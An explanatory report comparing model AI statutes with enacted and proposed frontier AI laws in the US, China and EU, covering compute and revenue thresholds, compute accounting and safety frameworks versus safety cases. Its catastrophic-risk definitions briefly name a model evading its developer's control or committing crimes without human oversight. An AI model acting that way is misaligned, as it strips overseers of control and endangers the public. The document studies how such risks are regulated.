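# Model AI statutes: how safety provisions drafted by scholars and think tanks become law, or fail to

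## What a model AI statute is, and which drafts and laws to compare

A model statute is a complete draft law that someone outside a legislature writes and offers to lawmakers, who may adopt it whole, take parts of it or ignore it. Since 2023, law scholars, advocacy groups and at least one policy analyst working alone have written such drafts for artificial intelligence. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since passed laws on the most capable AI systems, and some duties in those laws look much like duties in the drafts. The drafts may not be the source of those duties, because companies, officials and legislators were working on the same ideas at the same time.

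A model statute is a draft law that is ready for a legislator to introduce. Unlike a policy paper, which can simply recommend that AI companies be more open about safety, it has to specify which companies it covers, what they must publish and by when, who checks, and what happens to a company that refuses.

Dean W. Ball, a policy analyst who had advised the White House on AI earlier in 2025, wrote a short federal draft that shows the parts of a model statute. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) starts with findings and definitions. For example, anyone who fine-tunes an existing model (trains it further for some purpose) counts as the developer of the result. The main safety duty requires companies that spend heavily on AI research to publish a "safety and security framework", which sets out which capabilities the company regards as dangerous,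 how it tests for them and at what point it would stop training or deployment. Companies already above the spending threshold get 180 days to publish one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would enforce the law using its existing penalties. A breach counts as an unfair or deceptive practice under the FTC Act, so the agency can seek civil penalties and court orders without Congress having to design a new scheme. For three years, the draft would also bar states from placing certain new duties on AI developers.

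Even a complete draft needs work before anyone introduces it. Ball's has two different definitions numbered 14, and it states the expiry of the three-year bar twice. A legislature's drafting office will catch these errors, but fitting the draft to existing law takes longer. Capitol Weekly's *Using model or uniform acts for bill drafting*, a guide to borrowing text for California bills, tells drafters to check whether the borrowed act conflicts with state law, whether state law already defines the same terms differently, and how courts elsewhere have interpreted the act. For AI drafts, there is little to check on the last point, since there was almost no frontier AI law for courts to interpret when these drafts were written.

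The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, has been unusually open about why it drafted model legislation. Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024) presents the group's first act, which combined permits for advanced AI, monitoring of hardware, changes to civil liability, a new government office and emergency powers. The group invited congressional offices to use part or all of it. Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) acknowledges that the successor act asked for more than Congress was then discussing, but calls it "something like the minimum set of policies that will need to pass". So one purpose was to put a full position on record. Another was to make the act easy for congressional offices to use. It came with a section-by-section explainer, a cost estimate and a two-page summary, and offices that found it too much could turn to three smaller policies.

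The group added that it did not mind whether its name stayed on anything a legislator's office used. That appeals to legislators, but it makes a provision harder to trace to its author, because the absence of the group's name doesn't show whether the group wrote it.

### An older practice

American states have adopted ready-made laws for well over a century. The Uniform Law Commission, a group of lawyers appointed by the states, first met in 1892 and has since produced more than 300 acts. The commissioners deliberately work slowly, spending at least two years on each draft and reviewing it section by section at two or more annual meetings. A majority of the states present, and no fewer than twenty, must approve a draft before it goes to the legislatures. The commission's best-known act is the Uniform Commercial Code, which all fifty states have enacted in whole or in part. The code took ten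 years to write and another fourteen to spread across the country, according to the Illinois Legislative Reference Bureau (2024). By comparison, the Center for AI Policy released its second act about a year after its first.

The Uniform Law Commission wants every state to pass its uniform acts in the same words, but sameness matters less for its model acts. Its *What is a Model Act?* describes a model act as one that can largely achieve its purposes even if some states do not adopt all of it. The AI drafts are closer to model acts, since their drafters expect legislative offices to use parts of them.

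Other professional bodies also write model laws, with mixed success. The state guide *Uniform laws in Massachusetts* reports that Massachusetts enacted the American Bar Association's Business Corporation Act but is one of fourteen states that never adopted the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 after ten years of drafting.

These bodies mostly handle technical law. The Wisconsin Policy Project (2021), which counts 147 of the Commission's acts in Wisconsin law, notes that the Commission tries to avoid politically controversial subjects. Groups with a position to advance draft model bills on those subjects instead. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which brings conservative state legislators together with companies, has done so for decades. Catastrophic AI risk is one of the controversial subjects, and California's governor and legislature split over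 it in 2024.

China has its own form of the practice, the expert suggestion draft, in which scholars publish a full text before any official one exists. Rival teams under the jurists Liang Huixing and Wang Liming wrote whole civil codes this way in the early 2000s, and China adopted its official code in 2020. An early AI example is the *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), written by a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, and translated into English by DigiChina. It has the same basic components as Ball's draft but is much more restrictive. A National AI Office would keep a "negative list" of risky products and services, and nobody could develop or offer anything on the list without a permit, which the office would normally grant or refuse within 45 days.

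### Terms the laws share

Developers train an AI model by running examples through it and gradually adjusting the many numbers inside it, called weights. Each addition or multiplication in this process is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training computation is the total number of these operations. Laws use it because it roughly indicates how capable a model will be and developers can estimate it before training starts.

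Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, not the speed at which they run. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a detailed comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, mistakenly expands FLOPs as operations "per second", which measures how fast a chip runs. A statute with the same error in its definitions would set a threshold that nobody could sensibly apply to a training run.

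A frontier model is a general-purpose model near the limit of current capability. Because "near the limit" is too vague for a court to apply, most of the US texts use a numerical threshold instead. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), and the total includes the computation used for any later substantial modification, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

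The same bill defines catastrophic risk in a way typical of the American texts. There must be a foreseeable risk that a model contributes materially to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about by one of a few routes:

- the model helps someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, with assistance not otherwise publicly available
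- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft
- the model evades the control of its developer or user

Much harm falls outside this. A thousand separate AI-assisted frauds that together cost $2 billion would probably not count, because no single incident meets the threshold. Ball's draft sets a higher casualty threshold, at more than 100 people. The European rules are broader and include violations of fundamental rights and damage to the environment.

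Legal status matters as much as content when comparing texts. A bill is a proposal that a legislator has formally introduced, and it binds nobody until the legislature passes it and, in the American states, the governor signs it or lets it become law. Even a signed text may not be final. New York's governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it afterwards, a practice called a chapter amendment, so a comparison that uses the version the legislature first passed can misstate the law.

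A voluntary code binds only the companies that sign it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is unusual because it is tied to a binding law. The EU AI Act places four broadly worded duties on developers of the most capable models (evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, and cybersecurity), and the code sets out measures for meeting them. Developers that don't sign the code must still meet the four duties.

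### The texts

The first five rows below are model statutes in the strict sense, meaning that people outside the legislature wrote the whole text. The rest are official texts.

| Text | Date | Author | Kind of author | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Law 1.0 (China) | August 2023 | Research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | Scholars | Unofficial draft |
| AI Law, scholars' suggestion draft (China) | March 2024 | Group including scholars at China University of Political Science and Law | Scholars | Unofficial draft |
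| Responsible Advanced AI Act (US) | April 2024 | Center for AI Policy | Advocacy group | Not enacted |
| Responsible AI Act (US) | April 2025 | Center for AI Policy | Advocacy group | Not enacted |
| AI Transparency and Innovation Act (US) | 2025 | Dean W. Ball | Individual analyst | Not enacted |
| SB 1047 (California) | 2024 | Senator Scott Wiener | Legislator, with sponsor organisations | Vetoed, September 2024 |
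| EU AI Act | June 2024 | European Commission, then Parliament and Council | EU institutions | Law |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Experts working under the EU's AI Office | Appointed experts | Voluntary code |
| SB 53 (California) | September 2025 | Senator Scott Wiener | Legislator, with sponsor organisations | Law |
| RAISE Act (New York) | December 2025 | Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes | Legislators | Law, with chapter amendment |
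| SB 315 (Illinois) | July 2026 | Members of the Illinois legislature | Legislators | Law |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | July 2026 | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Legislators | Bill in Congress; revised version from Trahan |

No legislature has enacted any of the five model statutes whole. If they have had influence, it must lie in their parts.

The two California bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, are the easiest to mistake for model statutes because advocacy groups openly backed them. California committee analyses list an outside group as a bill's sponsor when the group is a source of the bill. The sponsors listed for SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Action California and Encode Justice. Those listed for SB 53 were Encode (the same group under a shorter name), Economic Security Action California and the Secure AI Project. A sponsor may supply the idea,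 some of the wording and much of the lobbying, but the legislator who introduces the bill controls the text, and the listing alone does not show who wrote which clause.

Outside groups also influenced the FRONTIER Act, but less directly, by lobbying on a text that legislators had already written. Obernolte and Trahan first circulated their own discussion draft, then revised it. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, credits the two members with "substantial engagement and feedback" and welcomes the revised auditing provisions.

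Anyone who cites that bill should also say which version they mean. The version introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026) would have displaced state laws such as SB 53. By early December Trahan had released a revised version, which leaves stronger state laws in place, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Obernolte had not formally joined the revised version.

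### Five outcomes for a provision

Finding out what became of a provision requires comparing an earlier text with a later one. The earlier text may be a model statute, a failed bill or a previous version of the same bill. There are five possible outcomes, and the CSIS comparison includes an example of each.

- Copied: the later text keeps the rule in the same or nearly the same terms. SB 53 reused the 10²⁶ line for training computation that SB 1047 had drawn a year earlier.
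- Weakened: the rule still binds but demands less. SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and SB 53 gives them 15 days unless someone faces imminent death or serious injury, when the limit is 24 hours.
- Made optional: the company may choose. For part of 2025 the text of SB 53 obliged developers to retain an outside evaluator, whereas the final law only has them disclose whether they used one.
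- Turned into a study or pilot: an official looks into the matter instead of acting on it. Where the EU act lets the AI Office designate a smaller model as risky, an interim text of SB 53 had the attorney general send the legislature a report on such developers.
- Dropped: the later text has nothing in its place. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains that duty.

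The study example fits least well, because CSIS does not mention any stronger power in SB 53 that the report replaced, and legislators later dropped the report too.

"Copied" here means that two texts match, wherever the words came from. The 10²⁶ figure appeared in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 in 2023, before any of the state bills, and CSIS treats the order as the reference point for most of them. A long run of matching definitions is better evidence of borrowing than one shared number. For example, Davis Wright Tremaine's law firm note *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois's SB 315 closely tracks the definitions, thresholds and structure of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act.

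Each outcome applies to a provision in one particular text, because the same idea can become law in one state and fail in another. New York's legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from the RAISE Act before it became law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that, seven months after New York's governor signed the act, Illinois became the first state to require an independent audit every year.

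## Deciding which companies and models are covered

Drafters have used six tests to specify whom a frontier AI law binds: the computation used to train a model, the cost of that computation, the developer's revenue, its spending on AI research, the number of people who use its products, and designation by an official. Most texts combine two or three. Government and industry mostly agree that the law should treat the most advanced systems as a separate category (Bullock et al., *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, 2024), but they agree much less about where that category begins.

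Training computation is predictable before training starts, and regulators can see which companies are scaling up by tracking the resources that training consumes (Caputo 2025). SB 53 uses the advance estimate to cover a developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the computation threshold, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*.

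### Working out a model's computation

The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. The formula multiplies by six because, for each token, each weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training software calculates how to adjust that weight. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and only these active parameters count toward the estimate.

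Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This total is nearly ten times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations for its heavier duties, and 4% short of the American threshold of 10²⁶. Training on another two trillion tokens would take it over the American threshold. The formula is only an approximation, so a developer this close would need to count its operations properly.

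The formula also covers only the first stage, pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune the model and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. When legislators first proposed computation thresholds, the standard view was that these later stages took about 1% of the total. By mid-2025 industry observers put the share at 10 to 20%, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. The difference decides whether an American law covers the example model:

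| Later training as a share of the total | Total computation | Over 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 9.6 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 1% | 9.7 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 10% | 1.07 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| 20% | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

SB 53 expressly counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning and modifications toward its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Gluck's comparison treats this as a difference from the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, which used the same threshold.

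A clause like SB 53's can have an odd result when one company modifies another's model. Suppose a start-up downloads the example model and adds 5 × 10²⁴ operations of its own, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10²⁶. On a literal reading, the start-up has trained a frontier model, although it did only about 5% of the computation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has such a clause, which names fine-tuning and reinforcement learning among the modifications that count. SB 1047 had a separate test for fine-tuned models, which covered them only if the fine-tuning itself cost at least $10 million.

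Drafters also have to decide what counts as part of a training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the computation used to generate artificial training data should count, and whether work counts twice when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy. If a model keeps learning after release, everyday use might count as training too. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting repeated work and discarded branches of development, because developers could otherwise keep much of their work out of the total. Two states whose laws both use the figure 10²⁶ could answer these questions differently, so the same model could be covered in one and exempt in the other.

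### The American line and its money tests

CSIS reports that the 10²⁶ figure in Executive Order 14110 was also a benchmark for the EU's negotiators, working on their own rules for frontier models at about the same time. The figure was always a rough proxy, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had shown models above this threshold to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most supporters of SB 1047 defended the threshold as a way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

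Critics of SB 1047 objected that as computation got cheaper, a threshold set at a fixed number of operations would cover far more than frontier models. Legislators responded by limiting coverage to models whose computation also cost at least $100 million.

If, for example, a chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $139 million, so any model over the computation line also meets the $100 million cost test. If the price halves, 10²⁶ operations cost about $69 million, and a model needs about 1.4 × 10²⁶ before the law covers it. A cost test therefore limits the law to the biggest spenders, but it exempts increasingly capable models as prices fall. The drafter also has to specify how to price computation for a company that owns its chips.

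The June 2025 version of RAISE had the same two conditions. It also covered only companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on computation for frontier models, and it exempted accredited universities doing academic research.

SB 53 replaced the cost test with a revenue test. Revenue is easy to check from a company's accounts, and a high threshold spares start-ups. But a revenue test can miss a company that has raised billions of dollars and not yet sold anything. SB 53 reduces this problem with two tiers, described in *California's SB 53*, a guide to the law by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a transparency report before deploying it and must report critical safety incidents. Only "large" frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework. CSIS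 treats the revenue test as a condition for being covered at all, which is wrong for California.

New York put the $500 million revenue test into the final RAISE Act, and Illinois's SB 315 closely follows both laws.

The federal drafts have kept the 10²⁶ threshold but changed the financial tests. Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, required revenue above $50 million even for the lowest tier, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. The higher tier began at $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In July the FRONTIER Act dropped the revenue test for the lowest tier and based the higher tiers on both revenue and AI spending.

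The June draft would not have covered a start-up that spent $5 billion on training and had no revenue. Under the July text, the start-up would have the basic duties but would not count as a large developer, however much it spent.

| Text | Test of the model | Test of the company |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million of computation | None |
| RAISE, as passed in June 2025 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over $100 million spent on computation for frontier models |
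| SB 53 and the final RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million annual revenue, for large developers |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $50 million revenue; over $500 million for large developers |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Large: over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
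| Ball's draft, safety framework duty | None | At least $1 billion research spending in 36 months |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Over $5 million of computation | Over $100 million of computation in 12 months |
| EU AI Act, heavier duties | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | None |

### Lower lines in Europe and Michigan

The EU covers many more models. According to CSIS, the EU's basic duties, technical documentation and a copyright policy, start at 10²³ operations, and the four heavier duties start at 10²⁵. The AI Office can also designate a smaller model as subject to the heavier duties. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the European Commission can change the thresholds through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

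Designation is the only one of the six tests that can cover a small model that turns out to be dangerous. However, a developer below the threshold cannot be sure that it will stay exempt. Designation also requires an office with enough expertise to judge individual models.

Michigan's HB 4668, still at an early stage in mid-2026, sets its thresholds in dollars rather than operations. It would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in computation if the developer also spent more than $100 million on computation for its models over the previous 12 months. At the $2 per chip-hour used above, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The bill would therefore reach models well below the EU's upper threshold, but only at companies that spend heavily overall.

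CSIS suspects that the bill's authors were thinking of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that reportedly cost only about $6 million. The final training run of such a model may be cheap, but it can follow hundreds of experiments, and the $100 million test includes their cost.

### How many models are over each line

Outsiders can only estimate these numbers, because many developers do not publish their training computation. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10²⁶ in May 2026 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Epoch AI's page on models above 10²⁵ lists 33, compared with the CSIS total of about 18. The two counts may come from different dates, and Epoch AI also searched image and video generators for its page.

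SB 53's coverage depends on the computing operations a developer actually used, even if outsiders can't estimate them, so CSIS is wrong to infer that the law's revenue tier would cover only xAI and OpenAI. The figure of three is better read as a minimum for May 2026.

The number of covered models will probably grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI projects that the number above the American threshold will grow from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030, and warns that the threshold could become hard to administer within a few years.

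### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball, who wrote the short federal draft described earlier, and the law scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that a frontier law should cover large AI developers as companies, regardless of which models they build. They compare AI with banking, where financial law mostly regulates the institution because a bank's products can become dangerous overnight if something goes wrong inside the bank. Pharmaceutical law can regulate each drug separately because a drug changes little after it ships.

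They mainly argue that training computation has become a worse guide to capability. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. It does better when given more computation while answering, which doesn't count as training computation. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

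Other risks do not come from any single model. A developer might fail to stop a foreign government from stealing a secret training method, or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff. A law could base coverage on specific dangerous capabilities, but a developer could then avoid coverage by not testing for them.

Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect a spending threshold to need updating less often than a computing threshold, since the leading companies change more slowly than their models. A spending threshold also avoids having to define a "new" model. A company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities it has found, instead of making a disclosure at each release.

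One objection to a spending threshold is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and the few companies at the frontier would find it hard to hide such a scheme. A more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies with small budgets. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer to this. But a threshold of 10²⁶ operations has the same weakness, so this is a stronger reason to add a designation power than to return to a computation threshold.

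The American laws follow this approach only in part. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act put duties on the whole company, but they cover a company only if it trains a model above 10²⁶. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss such hybrids and think they could be a sensible intermediate step. Legislators probably didn't first get the idea of a company-level test from their paper, which appeared in July 2025, after New York had passed its $100 million spending test in June. SB 53's revenue test isn't one of the paper's examples either, and may reflect a wish to spare small companies.

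The spending test in the FRONTIER Act is a closer match, and it resembles Ball's own draft statute more than the paper. The draft replaced $1 billion in one year with $1 billion over a rolling 36 months, including spending by affiliates. The FRONTIER Act uses the same amount and period, and also includes affiliates. The combination of amount, period and affiliate rule is specific enough to suggest borrowing or a common source. However, Ball's draft counts only spending on frontier research, while the act counts spending on AI development in general, including security and evaluation.

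If the example model's developer has spent $20 billion but keeps every model's total computation at 9.6 × 10²⁵, Ball's draft applies but the FRONTIER Act doesn't.

Ball also sets a user threshold, but for a separate duty. A developer with an average of 25 million monthly users in the United States must publish a document describing how its model is meant to behave, if minors might foreseeably use its products. A user threshold suits harms that grow with the audience, but it would be a poor test for catastrophic risk because a model that a company uses only internally has no outside users.

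### What happened to the rules for small models

Distillation means training a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate a more capable one. The June 2025 version of RAISE covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. The final act has no such clause.

CSIS suggests New York's legislators probably realised that other techniques could also produce small, powerful models, which a clause about distillation would miss. That is a reasonable criticism. CSIS calls DeepSeek-R1 a distilled model, for example, but the title of DeepSeek's paper credits reinforcement learning.

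A simpler explanation is that New York seems to have replaced its definitions with California's as a set, and California's had no distillation clause. The final act also took SB 53's revenue test, its threshold of 50 casualties instead of 100, and its coverage of loss of control. To support the CSIS account, the drafting history would have to show a separate discussion of distillation.

A drafter can cover distilled models without naming them as a category by counting the "teacher" model's computation toward the smaller model's total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* recommends this and notes that the European Commission also supports it. A small model distilled from one that used 2 × 10²⁶ operations would then exceed the American threshold.

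Earlier drafts of California's SB 53 let the attorney general update the definitions of terms such as "frontier model" by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Under the final law, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, and the legislature has to adopt them.

CSIS compares the attorney general's role to the EU's designation power. But the interim text's report on smaller developers was much weaker than that power, because the attorney general could not extend the law to those developers without new legislation.

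Neither source explains why even this provision was removed. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, which is a reason to keep such a provision. The final text is consistent with two explanations: legislators may have wanted to decide for themselves whom the law covers, or companies may have objected to an open-ended power.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary would review them at least every two years and aim to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary could release companies from the law if computation became cheaper, but Congress would have to amend the act to cover a model trained with 10²⁵ operations that proved dangerous.

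## Writing the main duty: safety cases or published safety frameworks

A law on dangerous AI models can require a developer to prove that a particular model is safe enough, in a document called a safety case. Or it can require the developer to publish its own policy for managing catastrophic risk, called a safety framework, and follow it. California, New York and Illinois have all chosen frameworks. No frontier AI law in those states or the EU requires a safety case by name, and the closest equivalent in substance is a report under the EU's voluntary code.

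### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Other industries have used them for decades. Operators of British offshore oil platforms, for example, have had to submit one to the safety regulator since the 1990s. The requirement followed the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people.

Suppose a developer wants to release a chatbot that might help an amateur make a biological weapon. Its safety case would have four parts:

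1. Claim: releasing the model on the company's website will not materially raise the chance that an amateur produces a pathogen capable of killing more than 50 people.
2. Argument: the model could raise that chance only by giving amateurs useful help that they can't get elsewhere, and it doesn't give them any.
3. Evidence: the developer runs a trial in which 100 untrained volunteers attempt a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. Of the 50 who have only a search engine, 6 succeed. Of the 50 who also have the model, 7 succeed.
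4. Reviewer: an official who doesn't work for the developer looks for gaps, then accepts the case or rejects it.

A good reviewer would probably reject this one. The two groups did almost equally well, but they are so small that the trial can't rule out that the model raises an amateur's chance of success by 15 percentage points, from 12% to 27% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The developer could run a bigger trial. It could also argue that its safeguards stop users from getting dangerous answers, but it would then need evidence about how well the safeguards hold up and how hard it is to steal the model's weights.

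The reviewer should also check that the volunteers used the version of the model that the company plans to release. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a commentary on the federal discussion draft of June 2026, points out that the draft has no such check. Companies would identify a model by details such as its release date, languages and intended use, so a company could assess one version and release another, and the records the draft requires would not show the difference.

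The main legal effect of requiring a safety case is to put the burden of proof on the developer. If the evidence is inconclusive, as it is for AI safety, the developer can't release the model. Under a safety framework, inconclusive evidence stops a release only if the company's own policy requires it.

### What a safety framework promises

A framework describes a company's general approach to all of its frontier models. The discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) requires the framework to describe how the company sets the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous, tests models against them, uses the results to decide on release, and protects model weights. The draft itself doesn't set any threshold or name any test.

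Two companies could therefore write very different policies on biological weapons and both comply. One might write that it "considers the results of appropriate testing before each release". That policy is almost impossible to break, because the company could consider an alarming result, release the model anyway, and still have kept its promise. The other might write that it will not release a model if a trial fails to rule out a doubling of amateurs' success rate, which would have blocked the release in the example above.

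*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and found many commitments too vague for a reader to predict what the company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept the commitment. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score 54%. A law requiring current best practice would therefore raise most companies' scores a lot, but only to about half the maximum.

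### Four strengths of duty

The strongest duty requires the developer to prove safety to an official before proceeding. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early scholarly proposal, considered licences for frontier models alongside risk assessments before release. Two of the model statutes described earlier use permits. An office could issue permits from a checklist without reading a safety case, but a permit system at least puts the burden of proof on the developer.

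Under a reasonableness standard, a developer can go ahead without permission, but a court may later find that it took too few precautions. SB 1047 used this standard, as did the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025. That version required companies to have reasonable safety protocols and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

A duty to follow one's own published policy lets a company choose its precautions and then binds it to them. SB 53 and the federal drafts create this duty by requiring a company to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its policy. Without "implement" and "comply with", a company could publish a strict policy and ignore it, unless a law against deception applied.

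| Duty, strongest first | Text | Operative words or substance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove safety to an official | Model Law 1.0 (China) | Permit needed for anything on the negative list | Unofficial draft |
| | Responsible Advanced AI Act (US) | Permits for advanced AI | Not enacted |
| Meet a general standard | SB 1047 (California) | "reasonable care" | Vetoed |
| | RAISE Act, June 2025 version | No release that creates an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | Replaced by chapter amendment |
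| | EU AI Act | "assess and mitigate" systemic risks | Law |
| Follow your own policy | SB 53, final RAISE Act, SB 315 | "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework | Law |
| | Great American AI Act | The same verbs, with optional rules on "minimum quality" | Discussion draft |
| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The same verbs, with compulsory "minimum requirements" | Bill in Congress |
| Publish a policy | Ball's draft | Publish a safety and security framework | Not enacted |
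| | Anthropic's proposal | Publish a framework and don't lie about following it | Company proposal |

The EU AI Act is hard to classify. It requires companies to mitigate risk whatever their own policies say, so its duty is stronger than those in the American state laws. But the act doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough, and leaves that to the Code of Practice.

### The EU's model report

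Developers that sign the code have to write a framework. They also have to send the EU's AI Office a "model report" for each model before putting it on the market. The report has to explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, including what safety margin the developer has allowed, and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. In the example above, one such condition might be a larger trial showing that amateurs do much better with the model.

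This supplies three of the four parts of a safety case: a claim about a particular model, an argument for it and the evidence behind the argument. The fourth part, review by a regulator, is weaker because the AI Office receives the report and can follow it up, but the company can release the model before the office accepts the report. Each company also sets its own level of acceptable risk, which it has to justify. The EU therefore comes close to requiring safety cases from the companies that sign the code, but the binding law does not require them from everyone.

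METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has made safety frameworks easier to write. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template based mainly on the code, with some ready-to-use wording and blanks for the company to fill in. METR put it in the public domain, so any developer can copy it. It works like a model statute for company policies and has the same weakness, because the strength of a company's commitments depends on what it writes in the blanks.

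### The federal test of acceptable risk

The Great American AI Act draft comes closer than any state law to defining how safe is safe enough. It defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as mitigation adequate to ensure that the "anticipated benefits of a frontier model outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and size of both. The FRONTIER Act keeps this test almost word for word.

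Suppose a model will bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the benefits outweigh the risk and the model passes under the federal definition. Now suppose a $100 million precaution would cut the chance to 0.1%, reducing the expected harm by $9 billion, ninety times the precaution's cost. A court applying a reasonableness standard would normally expect the company to take that precaution, because negligence law compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. The federal definition doesn't require it, because the model already passes without it.

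The definition also allows a higher risk of catastrophe as a model becomes more useful. If the benefits doubled to $100 billion, the same model would pass as long as its chance of catastrophe was below 10%.

Estimating the benefits is another problem. The Oxford research group AIGI (2025) concludes that the benefits of advanced AI remain hard to measure and that comparing them with the risks needs much more work. The developer would probably supply the estimates. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, for example, the company already outlines each frontier model's anticipated benefits, though it uses them to find comparable models rather than to decide how much risk to accept. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* objects that outside assessors would be certifying a balance of benefits and risks that the developer controls.

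Neither federal text makes developers meet the test as part of the framework duty. The phrase appears instead in the rules for the independent organisations that assess developers. Bullock's analysis of the June draft, *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), finds it unclear what would happen to a developer whose mitigation turned out to be inadequate. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives goes a little further, because the largest developers would have to write down what they plan to do about each recommended fix and could face fines for failing to respond. The bill doesn't directly require them to make the fix, but regulations could specify when corrective action becomes mandatory.

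The outside assessor would have to work out whether the model is safe enough. In a safety case, the developer has to make that argument for its own model, so this isn't a safety case either.

### From company policy to state law

The safety framework began as a voluntary company policy. Anthropic published the first well-known one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. These policies name dangerous capabilities in advance, require testing for them, and tie stronger precautions to the results. The companies created this form of document, but scholars had already suggested some of the method. *Frontier AI Regulation*, from July 2023, proposed that developers assess a model's risks and use the results to decide whether to release it.

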